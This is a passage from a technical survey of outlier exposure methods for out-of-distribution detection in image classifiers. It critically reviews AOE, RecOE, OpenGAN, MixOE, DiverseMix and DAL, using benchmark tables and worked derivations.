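### Whether training outliers must resemble test outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that OE can help even when the training outliers are not close to the test outliers. They cite the house-number classifier that could detect emojis and a handwritten-digit classifier whose AUPR rose from 94.2% to 97.0% with web images as the training outliers. Both classifiers already detected outliers well without OE, so these results show more clearly that OE did no harm than that its benefits transfer to different kinds of outliers.

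The artificial test sets for CIFAR-100 are stronger evidence for the claim. Photographs from the web look nothing like random noise, yet training on them raised the AUROC on Gaussian noise from 64.7% to 95.7%. But the effect is not dependable. With Tiny ImageNet as the known data, the AUROC on noise made only of extreme pixel values rose only slightly, from 62.0% to 65.1%, even though the training outliers came from thousands of classes.

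Later work suggests that, among photographs, detection depends a good deal on how closely the test outliers resemble the training outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports an OE model for CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 99.5% on OpenImages, a large photograph collection, and 78.0% on 80 Million Tiny Images. The paper excludes OpenImages from its average over test sets, apparently because the training outliers came from it. If so, a detector could be almost perfect on the broad photograph collection that supplied its training outliers and mediocre on another.

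*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an even sharper contrast. They trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with OE on 597 classes from Tiny ImageNet's parent collection, chosen to share no categories with the test sets. The detector then accepted 0.2% of Tiny ImageNet test images as familiar, but 61.3% of CIFAR-10 images. Their benchmark counts both test sets as near-OOD and reports an average of 30.7%, which is far from either rate. The training outliers came from the same source as the Tiny ImageNet test images and probably shared their style, which is the kind of closeness Wang and colleagues had pointed to.

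CIFAR-10 seems to be hard for a CIFAR-100 detector to recognize as out-of-distribution, whichever outlier set is used in training. The AUROC was 75.7% with 80 Million Tiny Images in 2018, 75.5% in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* and 76.7% in the experiment of Wan and colleagues, though the networks differed as well as the outliers. The 2018 baseline without any outliers was 75.4%. The collections may have had too few images close to CIFAR-100's classes. It is also possible that no collection would help much, because a network that has to be confident about CIFAR-100's pickup trucks can hardly be unsure about the trucks in CIFAR-10.

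On balance, the 2018 claim is right about some outliers far from the known classes, and it was an important correction to the pessimism OD-test had encouraged. It doesn't hold for outliers near the known classes, where a detector is most likely to need help.

### Softer targets for outliers

Researchers have since changed almost every part of OE, including its target of equal probabilities. Wan and colleagues argue that this target discards useful information. If the known classes are cat, dog and truck and the outlier is a school bus, it is reasonable for a network to give truck a higher probability than cat, but OE trains it to give them equal probabilities. One gradient step of size η on the logits shrinks the gap between logits i and j by η(p_i − p_j), and this continues as long as any gap remains, an effect Wan and colleagues call over-softening.

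Their method, Adaptive Confidence OE (AOE), replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction. It divides the logits by a temperature T greater than 1 and applies the softmax again. With T = 2, the earlier prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine becomes a target of about 0.51 and 0.054. If the target is held fixed during the step, the derivative for the top logit is then 0.91 − 0.51 = 0.40, about half of OE's 0.81, so the network becomes less confident but still ranks the same class first. With an infinite temperature, the target is uniform and AOE is the same as ordinary OE.

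The temperature T is learned during training, within limits of 1 and 10, and the finished detector doesn't use it. Another loss term pulls the softened prediction towards equal probabilities, which keeps T from falling to 1, where it would leave the network's confidence unchanged. T settled between 1.5 and 2 and drifted down towards the end of training.

Wan and colleagues support this with a theorem about the separation margin, which is the average top probability on known images minus the average on outliers. They derive an upper limit for the margin and conclude that uniform targets make the margin worse. That conclusion doesn't follow easily from the limit. If the network gave every outlier exactly equal probabilities, its average top probability on them would be 1/K, the lowest possible value, and the limit would be at its highest, ignoring a remainder term. Any harm from uniform targets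 must therefore come from their effect on known images or on outliers the network hasn't seen, so the case for AOE rests on its experiments.

These experiments used a ResNet-18 network and followed the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol. The outliers for both CIFAR datasets were the 597 Tiny ImageNet classes. The outliers for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of the 1,000-class ImageNet, were the other 800 classes. FPR95 here has its other meaning, the share of outliers accepted when 95% of known images are accepted. The AOE figures are for the version that learns the temperature and the network weights together.

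| Known data | Test outliers | FPR95, OE | FPR95, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 35.2% | 33.1% |

The 9.11-point gain for far-OOD on CIFAR-100 in the paper's abstract is based on the better of two versions of AOE in each case.

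Most of that one large gain comes from house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 51.8% to 24.7%, but with a standard deviation of almost 10 points between runs. The gain also depends on the network. With a WideResNet, OE's far-OOD figure was 36.3% and AOE lowered it only to 35.0%, so changing the network helped more than changing the target.

A control experiment also casts some doubt on the explanation. Wan and colleagues gave the outliers random soft targets, which carry no information about which known class an outlier resembles. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the far-OOD figure from 54.8% to 50.2%, more than half of AOE's improvement. On CIFAR-10, it made the figure slightly worse. Part of the benefit may therefore come from preserving the resemblance between school bus and truck, and part from avoiding a rigid uniform target.

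They acknowledge that AOE needs outliers with some relation to the known classes. If an outlier resembles none of them, the network's softened prediction is already close to uniform, so AOE adds little to OE. They also found that adding more outliers didn't always improve results, which agrees with the 2018 findings on size.

OE looks less effective in their results than in those of 2018. On ImageNet-200, OE accepted 35.2% of far-OOD images and plain MSP accepted 35.4%. T2FNorm, which rescales a network's features during training and uses no outliers, accepted 25.3%. OE did better than both on near-OOD images, accepting 52.6% against 54.8% for MSP and 55.7% for T2FNorm.

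### Using the features instead of the output

OE and AOE both work on the class probabilities, which compress what the network has computed about an image into one number per class. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RecOE, which applies the outliers earlier, to the features from which the network computes its logits.

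RecOE learns two subspaces, each a small set of directions in feature space. One should capture how known images vary and the other how the auxiliary outliers vary. For CIFAR-10 each has 64 directions, and for ImageNet-1K, the thousand-class ImageNet, 512. To score an image, the method rescales its feature vector to length one, subtracts an average, and measures how much of the vector lies outside each subspace. The squared length of the leftover part is the reconstruction error E, and the score is

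score = E(outlier subspace) − E(known subspace)

As a two-dimensional example without the averages, let the known subspace be the horizontal axis and the outlier subspace the vertical axis. The feature vector (0.8, 0.6) has a leftover of 0.6 from the horizontal axis and 0.8 from the vertical axis. The errors are the squares of these, 0.36 and 0.64, so the score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A positive score means that the known subspace describes the image better.

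Training adjusts the network and both subspaces together. Alongside the classification loss, one term lowers each group's error in its own subspace. A second term adds max(0, m − E), where E is an image's error in the opposite subspace, to push E up towards a margin m. A third discourages the subspaces from sharing directions. Removing the second term hurt detection most, raising FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 4.4% to 29.2%. For ImageNet-1K, Shen and colleagues set m to 5. The error of a unit-length vector with an average subtracted can't exceed 4, so in that experiment the second term never reaches zero and keeps pushing the error up for every image.

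The reported gains over OE are much larger than AOE's. With Tiny ImageNet as the outliers for CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell from 13.8% to 4.4% and AUROC rose from 97.5% to 98.7%. With ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of the full ImageNet collection, as the outliers for ImageNet-1K, FPR95 fell from 61.9% to 36.3% and AUROC rose from 81.6% to 91.1%. FPR95 is again the share of outliers accepted, but Shen and colleagues used different test sets from Wan and colleagues, so these results can't be used to rank the two methods.

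On CIFAR-10, the improvement came from the test sets on which OE was weak. OE accepted 44.9% of the Places365 scenes, while RecOE accepted 8.3%. On two other sets of scenes, iSUN and a shrunken version of LSUN, OE accepted none and RecOE accepted slightly under 1%. OE may have rejected every scene in these two sets because it had learned to recognise shrinking, as a binary classifier might, since Tiny ImageNet also consists of shrunken photographs.

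For ImageNet-1K, Shen and colleagues stress RecOE's near-OOD result, an FPR95 of 41.2% against 63.3% for the best competitor. The individual results show that their near-OOD sets are SUN and Places, two collections of scenery, which differ from the near-OOD sets in OpenOOD v1.5. On the far-OOD sets, RecOE accepted 31.5% of images, while Mahalanobis++, a post-hoc detector that measures distances between rescaled features and uses no outliers in training, accepted 27.9%. Its classifier was less accurate, however, at 68.7% compared with about 76% for the networks trained with outliers.

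It is unclear how much of RecOE's success comes from describing outliers. A version with only the known subspace had an FPR95 of 38.2% on ImageNet-1K, less than two points worse than the full method. A version with only the outlier subspace had 76.6%, worse than OE. The outliers probably still shaped the known subspace during training, because they were pushed out of it. Even so, most of RecOE's performance came from describing the known images well, and a description of the collected outliers was a poor detector by itself, as we would expect if the coverage objection is right.

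Shen and colleagues also tested a less varied outlier set, with 100 ImageNet-1K classes as the known data and 800 others as the outliers. RecOE lowered FPR95 from 69.2% to 63.6%, but its AUROC was 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for OE. They take this as a sign that RecOE doesn't depend solely on a diverse outlier set. The lower AUROC suggests that it depends on one quite heavily, though the experiment also changed the number of known classes. They leave open how much coverage affects the error and give no guarantee for outliers unlike those in training.

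## OpenGAN: using real outliers to choose a GAN discriminator

Outliers can also help a designer choose among many trained detectors. *OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) trained a GAN on the known classes, used its discriminator as the detector, and picked the version of the discriminator that did best on a set of real outliers. One variant used the outliers only for this selection, not for training.

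Self-driving cars motivated Kong and Ramanan's work. They show a street scene in which a leading segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, labels a child's stroller as a motorcycle, though a car should behave differently around the two. They accept the coverage objection and think it is fundamentally hard to collect outliers that represent everything outside the known classes. To address this, they use a generator to make artificial outliers, apply the discriminator to a classifier's features instead of pixels, and use real outliers to choose the discriminator.

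### From a binary classifier to OpenGAN

Kong and Ramanan start from the kind of binary classifier that did badly in OD-test. The classifier D takes an example x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x belongs to the closed set. Training maximises

average over known examples of log D(x) + λ_o × average over outliers of log(1 − D(x))

The weight λ_o balances the two groups. An output of 0.9 incurs a small penalty on a known example, where the term is ln 0.9, or about −0.11, but a large one on an outlier, where the term is ln 0.1, or about −2.30.

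A generator G can supply more outliers. It takes a list of random numbers z and turns it into an artificial example G(z). Fakes from a poor generator would be too easy to reject, so the generator learns to fool the classifier, which now plays the part of a GAN's discriminator. The full objective is

average over known examples of log D(x)
+ λ_o × average over outliers of log(1 − D(x))
+ λ_G × average over fakes of log(1 − D(G(z)))

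The discriminator maximises this sum and the generator minimises it. Only the last term depends on the generator, which lowers that term by producing fakes that the discriminator classifies as known examples. Many earlier GAN methods measured how well a network could reconstruct an input, or used fake images to train a separate classifier. OpenGAN instead uses the discriminator's output as its detection score.

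In the version that Kong and Ramanan recommend, x is a feature vector rather than an image. They train an ordinary classifier on the known classes and take its features from the layer just before the logits. The generator produces artificial feature vectors, which is easier than producing realistic photographs. The discriminator is about 2 MB, compared with 250 MB for the segmentation network they attach it to, so it adds little overhead when the system runs.

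A drawback of working on features is that no discriminator can tell dogs from cats if the classifier's features for the two overlap, as in the earlier example.

Setting λ_o to zero removes the real outliers from training and leaves an ordinary GAN, which Kong and Ramanan call OpenGAN-0. Earlier researchers had tried GAN discriminators as detectors and found that they worked badly, which Kong and Ramanan attribute to unstable training. OpenGAN-0 differs from those attempts mainly because Kong and Ramanan keep the checkpoint that best separates known examples from a validation set of real outliers.

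### Why the last checkpoint fails

A short calculation shows why the choice matters so much. Hold the generator fixed, and write p_closed, p_open and p_G for the probability densities of the known examples, the training outliers and the fakes. At each point x, the objective contributes

p_closed × log D + (λ_o p_open + λ_G p_G) × log(1 − D)

A sufficiently flexible discriminator can choose its output separately at every point. Call the first coefficient a and the second b. The derivative with respect to D is a/D − b/(1 − D), which is zero at D = a/(a + b). When a and b are both positive, the second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. The best discriminator is therefore

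D(x) = p_closed / (p_closed + λ_o p_open + λ_G p_G)

The table applies the formula to four made-up points, with λ_o = 1 and λ_G = 0.2.

| p_closed | p_open | p_G | Best D without fakes | Best D with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Any value | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Any value | Any value |

In the second row, known examples are rare but there are no training outliers, so the binary classifier accepts everything there with full confidence. Adding the generator's fakes lowers the output to 0.25. In the third row, the real data don't determine the output, so it depends on the fakes.

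The benefit disappears if the generator becomes too good. Suppose OpenGAN-0 has λ_G = 1 and a perfect generator, whose fakes have exactly the same distribution as the known examples, so p_G = p_closed. The optimal discriminator then outputs 1/2 wherever known examples can occur. If their density is positive everywhere, the output is 1/2 everywhere, and the discriminator can't rank any input above another. Changing λ_G only changes the constant, which is 1/1.2, or about 0.83, when λ_G = 0.2.

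Kong and Ramanan report this failure themselves, writing that adversarial training eventually produces a discriminator that can't tell known data from fakes. They tried using the last checkpoint and the one with the lowest training error, and neither worked. Training error is probably a poor guide because a discriminator can have a low error just because the generator is weak, and it learns little from crude fakes about where the known classes end.

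Real training outliers prevent a complete collapse but don't make a perfect generator useful. Suppose the outliers never overlap with the known examples and the generator again matches the known distribution. The discriminator's best output is then 1/(1 + λ_G) on known examples and 0 on the training outliers. The binary classifier outputs 1 and 0, so both rank the examples in the same order. In this idealised case, the fakes can improve the detector only while the generator is still imperfect and some fakes fall outside the known data.

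The coverage objection still applies to the last row of the table, where there are no known examples, training outliers or fakes. The training objective doesn't determine the discriminator's output there, so the output depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and what it learned elsewhere. A generator makes this unconstrained region smaller, but its training doesn't favor covering the region evenly, because it rewards placing fakes where the discriminator's output is high.

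### What validation outliers can and can't do

Choosing a checkpoint gives a designer far less freedom to fit the outliers than training does. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights, and a 2 MB discriminator has roughly half a million of them if each takes four bytes. The example code released with *OpenGAN* (2021) trains for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, so a designer who saved one checkpoint per epoch would use the selection set to choose one of 50 candidates.

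A collapsed discriminator should also fail on outliers of almost any kind, so even an unrepresentative set of them can expose it. Kong and Ramanan say performance is quite robust to the choice of validation outliers, even when they come from a different distribution than the test outliers.

But this needn't hold when checkpoints do well on different kinds of outliers. For example, one might have an AUROC of 95% on digits and 90% on photographs of unknown objects, while another has 97% on digits and 70% on the photographs. A designer who validates with digits will choose the second and lose 20 points on photographs. Selection also can't help if training never produced a good detector.

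### Results on classes held back from one dataset

In their first experiment, Kong and Ramanan divide the classes of a single dataset, for example by training on the digits 0 to 5 and treating 6 to 9 as outliers. For CIFAR-10, the code lists five ways to hold out four of the ten classes. One split uses cats, frogs, horses and ships as outliers, while the known classes include dogs and birds. Outliers from the same dataset are harder to detect than images from an unrelated one.

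The table gives the AUROC for MSP, for the best competing method on each dataset, and for OpenGAN-0 on pixels and on features.

| Dataset | MSP | Best competitor | OpenGAN-0, pixels | OpenGAN-0, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | 88.6% | 96.8% | 88.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.7% | 95.0% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.7% | 80.9% | 79.5% | 90.7% |

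OpenGAN-0 on features scores highest on every dataset, leading by almost ten points on Tiny ImageNet. Selecting the discriminator with real outliers isn't enough by itself, since the pixel version scores slightly below MSP on house numbers. Using features instead of pixels makes a large difference on house numbers and Tiny ImageNet, but almost none on CIFAR-10. Features also help a much simpler detector, which uses the distance to the nearest training example. With it, Kong and Ramanan obtained an AUROC on house numbers of 53.4% from pixels and 88.8% from features.

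The best competing results all come from the competing methods' own papers, so differences in networks and training may explain some of the gaps. More seriously, OpenGAN-0 seems to have benefited from the outliers it was tested on. Taken together, the text and table captions of *OpenGAN* (2021) show that its checkpoint was chosen on the same validation set used to compute the reported AUROC.

The data-loading code in *OpenGAN* is consistent with this. It returns the CIFAR-10 test images when the "validation" set is requested, and it also loads the same Tiny ImageNet images for "validation" and "test". The loaders don't split the images between the two sets, but a separate script could have, so this doesn't prove that the experiments reused every image.

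Reusing the images would matter less than reusing the classes. With four of ten classes held back, the CIFAR-10 test set has 6,000 known images and 4,000 outliers. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 97.3% on that set varies by chance by about 0.2 percentage points. Picking the best of 50 equally good checkpoints would inflate the result by about half a point if their errors were independent, and by less if the errors were correlated, as they usually are for successive checkpoints. That is too little to explain the lead on Tiny ImageNet, or even the 2.3-point lead on CIFAR-10.

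The test pictures are new, but they show the same classes as the outliers used to choose the discriminator, as was also the case when Liang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues tuned their detectors in 2017. New pictures of cats, frogs, horses and ships don't show how a discriminator chosen for rejecting those classes would handle an unfamiliar one. The comparison also gives OpenGAN-0 information that competitors such as MSP lack, since they need no outliers to compute their scores.

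In these results, GAN training on features produces very good discriminators at some points in training, but there is no evidence that a user could find one without a sample of the outliers that will appear at test time.

### When the outliers come from another dataset

Kong and Ramanan also ran a test using the three-dataset protocol. The known data were the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. The outliers came from CIFAR-10, house numbers, MNIST digits and Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. They built a detector with each of the four outlier datasets and tested it on all four, which gives 16 combinations, 12 of which use different outlier datasets for building and testing.

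| Detector | Use of the first outlier dataset | Mean AUROC on a different one |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier on pixels | Training | 51% |
| Binary classifier on features | Training | 89% |
| OpenGAN-0 on features | Selection | 98% |

The pixel classifier reached 99.9% when the training and test outliers came from the same dataset, but it was no better than guessing when they came from different datasets. This agrees with what Shafaei and colleagues found in 2018, though the contrast here is even sharper.

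*OpenGAN* reports two overall averages for this classifier, 77.2% in one table and 63.4% in another. The lower figure fits the individual results, since twelve scores averaging 51% and four averaging 99.9% have a mean of about 63%. The higher figure may describe another set-up. Either average obscures how completely the classifier fails on the unmatched pairs, because it also includes the matched ones.

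Moving from pixels to features accounts for 38 of the 47 points between the worst and best detectors. Both binary classifiers were trained on the same narrow set of outliers, so its narrowness did much less harm when the classifier used features. This is probably because a network trained to recognise 200 kinds of object discards many of the superficial differences that a classifier on pixels can exploit.

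The step from 89% to 98% is smaller but still valuable, because it cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 11% to 2%. In that step, fakes replace real outliers in training and the real outliers move to selection, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the fakes from the effect of using the outliers more sparingly. It does support the claim that validation outliers don't need to resemble test outliers, at least for outliers like these.

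The test outliers are mostly easy to detect. Digits, house numbers and street scenes look nothing like Tiny ImageNet's centred objects. CIFAR-10 is closer in content, but its images are half as wide and half as high. Enlarging them to match would blur them, and a detector could do well by detecting the blur. CIFAR-10 also shares classes with Tiny ImageNet, the same problem as in OD-test. The 98% is therefore good evidence of transfer between datasets that plainly differ from the known data, but little evidence that the detector can recognise unfamiliar objects in otherwise familiar pictures.

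### Unfamiliar objects in street scenes

The third experiment deals with those objects. The usual Cityscapes evaluation covers 19 classes, such as road, car and person. It ignores the other labelled categories, which include caravans, trailers, tunnels, bridges, guard rails and some catch-all groups, so segmentation networks don't learn them. Kong and Ramanan treated the ignored pixels as outliers. The detector has to find them in scenes whose lighting, camera and surroundings are all familiar.

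| Detector | Real outliers used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN-0 | No | 70.9% |
| MSP | No | 72.1% |
| Binary classifier | Yes | 86.1% |
| Full OpenGAN | Yes | 88.5% |

OpenGAN-0 did slightly worse than MSP, even though it used validation outliers to choose a checkpoint. One likely reason is that the generator's fakes didn't resemble the features of real unfamiliar objects, so none of the checkpoints had learned to reject those objects. Another is that a stroller's features may be too close to a motorcycle's for a GAN trained only on known classes to separate them.

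Most of the improvement came from training on real outliers. The binary classifier scored 14.0 points higher than MSP, and adding the generator raised the score by another 2.4 points, which removes about a sixth of the classifier's remaining ranking errors. In this experiment, artificial outliers helped when added to real ones but were a poor replacement for them.

Training on outliers did worse than using them to select a discriminator in the cross-dataset test, but the binary classifier succeeds here, where the training and test outliers come from the same kind of street and belong to the same labelled categories. In the example code, *OpenGAN* takes its training outliers from 1,000 street images, about a third of the 2,975 in the training split, and the test split has another 500. A detector trained on pixels from bridges and trailers will be tested on more bridges and trailers, so it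 is partly recognising extra classes.

Kong and Ramanan seem to have separated selection from testing more carefully for the street scenes. Their code includes an option to take only the last few images of the training split, which could serve for validation without reusing test images, but the categories are still the same.

For a car maker this may be acceptable, since its cars will pass more bridges and trailers. The ignored pixels represent likely deployment inputs quite well, as long as the cars stay on similar streets. They are also close to the known classes, because they appear in the same photographs. But the 88.5% doesn't measure what will happen when an object falls into none of the labelled categories. To measure that, an experimenter would have to leave one kind of object, such as trailers, out of both training and selection, and then test on it alone.

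### How OpenGAN fared in later tests

OpenGAN received an honourable mention for best paper at the 2021 International Conference on Computer Vision, but it did much less well when other researchers ran it. Zhang and colleagues compared many detectors under common rules in OpenOOD v1.5, and OpenGAN's AUROC was below plain MSP's and close to chance on CIFAR-10. Their benchmark excludes the categories used for selection from the test, which removes the advantage OpenGAN-0 had in its single-dataset experiment.

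That advantage may not explain the whole drop. OpenGAN-0 had also done well in the cross-dataset experiment, where selection and test outliers came from different sources. A re-run also changes the classifier, its features, the GAN's settings and the known classes, and any of these could produce a different series of checkpoints. Salehi and colleagues list unstable training and results that are hard to reproduce among the general weaknesses of GANs, and they describe the validation set as crucial in their summary of OpenGAN.

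A user would face the same uncertainty as the people who re-ran the method. When training is stable, detectors vary little between runs, so a poor choice of checkpoint does little harm. GAN training produces many bad discriminators along with the good ones, and the user has to select a good one by testing them on validation outliers. The detector's quality then depends heavily on a small set of images that may not resemble the inputs the system receives in use.

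## Extending a fixed outlier set by mixing images and by worst-case shifts

A designer who can't collect better outliers can still alter the ones already collected. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) introduces MixOE, which blends outlier images with images of the known classes. The team developed it after finding that ordinary OE didn't help with the outliers a specialised classifier is most likely to receive. For example, people who use a bird-identification app mostly photograph birds, so the usual outlier is a species the classifier wasn't trained on.

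### Unseen birds, cars, butterflies and aircraft

Zhang and colleagues built four tests from public collections of aircraft, cars, butterflies and North American birds. In each, they trained a classifier on most of the classes and held out the rest as fine-grained outliers, which are about as similar to the known classes as those classes are to each other. For coarse-grained outliers they used the other three collections, so they also tested the bird classifier on cars, butterflies and aircraft.

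This design avoids an ambiguity in the CIFAR tests, where a CIFAR-10 classifier with a "cat" class might reasonably label a leopard a cat. When the labels are individual species, an unseen species is plainly an outlier.

The auxiliary outliers came from WebVision, a set of pictures collected by searching Flickr and Google for the thousand ImageNet categories. Zhang and colleagues removed 491,000 pictures related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds, which left about 1.9 million. They then fine-tuned an ordinary classifier with OE for ten epochs.

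The table shows the share of outliers detected when the threshold accepts 95% of known images, averaged over three random choices of held-back classes. Each figure is 100% minus the FPR95 reported by Liang and colleagues. A detector that guesses at random would score 5%.

| Known classes | Held-back classes | Coarse outliers, MSP | Coarse outliers, OE | Fine outliers, MSP | Fine outliers, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
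| 90 aircraft | 10 | 71.2% | 98.8% | 21.4% | 20.1% |
| 150 cars | 46 | 87.4% | 99.9% | 56.1% | 52.5% |
| 150 butterflies | 50 | 88.5% | 93.4% | 32.8% | 31.0% |
| 200 birds | 55 | 68.7% | 98.0% | 22.4% | 21.4% |

With OE, the bird classifier detected nearly every car, butterfly and aircraft, although its training outliers included none of them. It still missed almost four in five unseen birds, slightly more than MSP did. Two variants of OE gave no reliable improvement on the fine outliers either. One was trained on the hardest outliers in the collection and did worse than MSP on all four datasets. The other replaced the top probability with an energy score computed from all the logits, and gained 1.0 point on aircraft but lost 9.9 on cars.

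To see why, Zhang and colleagues mapped the classifier's 2,048 features to two dimensions and plotted each group of images. The auxiliary outliers surrounded the coarse outliers. The fine outliers were spread over a much wider area, and many were near or inside the clusters of known images, where there were no auxiliary outliers.

The plots are consistent with the detection rates, but they can exaggerate the overlap. Zhang and colleagues trained the mapping only to separate the known classes, so it may discard whatever distinguishes a new species from a familiar one. Images that appear close together in the plot can also differ widely in the other 2,046 dimensions.

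The filtering also limits what this experiment can show about coverage. Removing every bird from the outliers was the right way to test whether OE carries over to unfamiliar kinds of input, but it left the outlier set, however varied, with nothing close to an unseen bird. The result shows that a network doesn't learn to reject new birds from pictures of other things. The experiment doesn't test how well adding pictures of extra bird species would work.

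### Blending known images with outliers

MixOE takes a known image, an outlier and a number λ between 0 and 1. In its linear version, it averages the two images pixel by pixel:

blend = λ × known image + (1 − λ) × outlier

In its cut version, it pastes part of one image into the other, and λ is the known image's share of the area. The training target is a similar mixture:

target = λ × (all probability on the correct class) + (1 − λ) × (equal probability for every class)

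Suppose there are ten classes and λ = 0.6, so the image is 60% training image and 40% outlier. The target probability is 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 for the correct class and 0.4/10 = 0.04 for each of the other nine. At λ = 1 the image is an ordinary training image, and at λ = 0 it is a pure outlier with a uniform target, as in OE. The target confidence falls linearly as λ goes from 1 to 0.

In OE, the derivative of the loss for the top logit is the top probability minus 1/10. In MixOE, it is the top probability minus 0.64 for this blend. If the network gives the blend's correct class a probability of 0.91, the derivative is 0.27, so a training step lowers that logit, but less than it would for a pure outlier. If the network gives it only 0.50, the derivative is −0.14 and the step raises the logit. MixOE therefore trains the network toward a particular confidence, while OE only pushes confidence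 down.

Training draws a new λ at each step. Zhang and colleagues made every value equally likely for linear blends, but favoured values near one half for the cut version on aircraft and cars. They chose these settings with held-out known images and WebVision outliers, without using any information about the test outliers. MixOE used at most 70,000 outliers, half as many as OE.

They also ran a control that mixed known images only with each other and used no outliers. The table gives the change in detection of fine outliers, in percentage points compared with MSP.

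| Known classes | OE | Known images only, linear | Known images only, cut | MixOE, linear | MixOE, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | −1.3 | +3.5 | +3.5 | +6.1 | +8.0 |
| Cars | −3.6 | +3.0 | +9.1 | +6.9 | +12.8 |
| Butterflies | −1.8 | +1.9 | +2.4 | +5.7 | +7.4 |
| Birds | −1.0 | +2.5 | +2.3 | +4.3 | +4.3 |

MixOE improved on MSP in every row, which OE never did. But the gains are modest given how low the detection rates were. The bird classifier detected 26.7% of unseen birds, up from 22.4%, so it still missed nearly three quarters of them.

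About half of MixOE's gain required no outliers. Averaged over the four datasets, the cut-and-paste version of MixOE gained 8.1 points, while cutting and pasting between known images alone gained 4.3. With linear blending, the gains were 5.8 and 2.7 points. Mixing is commonly used to help classifiers generalise, and MixOE also raised classification accuracy by about one point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mixed images close to the known classes act as extra training data, which these small datasets need.

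The training outliers contributed the other half, and they mattered more when the test outliers were coarse. Cutting only known images together made detection of coarse outliers worse on all four datasets, by up to 12.2 points. A mixture of two known images always has a target of at least 50% for one class, so this method never trains the network to spread its probability evenly across all classes.

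Combining that control with OE worked badly. Accuracy fell by up to 10%, and detection of fine outliers was as much as 20% below MSP. Some mixtures of known images have nearly the same features as auxiliary outliers, so training pushed the network toward both high and low confidence in the same region of feature space.

MixOE did worse than OE on easy cases. On birds, the cut version detected 91.9% of coarse outliers, compared with 98.0% for OE, so it missed about four times as many. The gains also varied with the choice of held-back classes. Linear blending raised detection of unseen aircraft from 29.9% to 41.4% in one split but lowered it from 18.5% to 16.5% in another. Each aircraft split has only about 330 held-back images, so chance can shift these rates by a couple of points.

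Yao and colleagues later compared their own method with MixOE, which did worse than plain OE on the CIFAR datasets and on near-OOD images with ImageNet-200 as the known data. They may not have tuned MixOE as carefully as its inventors would. Still, MixOE may mainly help specialised classifiers like the ones it was designed for.

### What a more diverse set guarantees

The bound derived by Yao and colleagues gives a general reason to want a wider outlier set. Call the auxiliary set A, and let H(A) contain every detector that does as well as possible on the known data and A together. For a trained detector h, the bound has the form

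E(h) ≤ T(h) + R(h) + max over g in H(A) of d(g, h*) + C

These are the same terms as before, in the same order. In the distribution-shift error, d(g, h*) measures how much g differs from an ideal detector h* on the inputs encountered in use.

In this argument, a set B is "more diverse" than a set A only if it contains every kind of outlier in A and others too. A set of furniture photographs and a set of flower photographs can't be ranked this way, because neither contains the other.

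If B is more diverse than A, a detector has to satisfy more conditions to belong to H(B), so H(B) is a subset of H(A). The distribution-shift error is a maximum over this set, so it can't be larger for B than for A. The subset claim requires that a single detector can do as well as possible on both the old and the new outliers, which is doubtful for outliers close to the known classes, such as CIFAR-100's pickup trucks.

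The guarantee can still allow large errors, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose the outliers a detector encounters in use are 40% furniture, 40% digits and 20% unseen birds, and the detectors are flexible enough to treat each kind separately. If the auxiliary set has only furniture, the worst detector in H(A) accepts all the digits and birds, which are 60% of the outliers. Adding digits reduces this to 20%, while adding more furniture doesn't change it.

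Yao and colleagues' method, DiverseMix, makes new outliers by blending collected ones. These blends fall between existing outliers, whereas MixOE's fall between outliers and known images. DiverseMix's blends count as new kinds of outlier, so the enlarged set is more diverse in the theorem's sense.

But adding blends of furniture and digits to the made-up set would leave the worst case at 20%. Nobody will show the system such a blend, and a fully flexible detector can reject every blend and still accept every bird. Blending helps only if learning to reject blends also changes how the network treats other images, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

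The case for diverseMix therefore rests on its experiments. Yao and colleagues report significant improvements on the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-200. They also compare it with other ways of altering outliers, but two of their tables give different results for colour changes and for cutting and pasting, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of blending matters.

### Training against the worst nearby outliers

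Blending images produces new outliers regardless of whether the network already rejects them. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduces distributional-augmented OOD learning (DAL), which instead trains the classifier against the most harmful set of outliers within a certain distance of the collected set.

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount one has to move the examples in one distribution to turn it into another. Suppose each image is a point on a line, with collected outliers at 0 and 10 and real outliers at 2 and 13. Moving 0 to 2 and 10 to 13 takes the least movement, so the distance is the average of 2 and 3, which is 2.5. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the collected set contains every distribution within distance ρ of it. The limit applies to the average, so with 100 outliers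 and ρ = 1, one could move all of them by 1 or a single one by 100.

For ordinary OE, Wang and colleagues derive a bound that in outline reads:

risk in use ≤ lowest achievable risk on the known data and auxiliary outliers + α × L × W + sampling error

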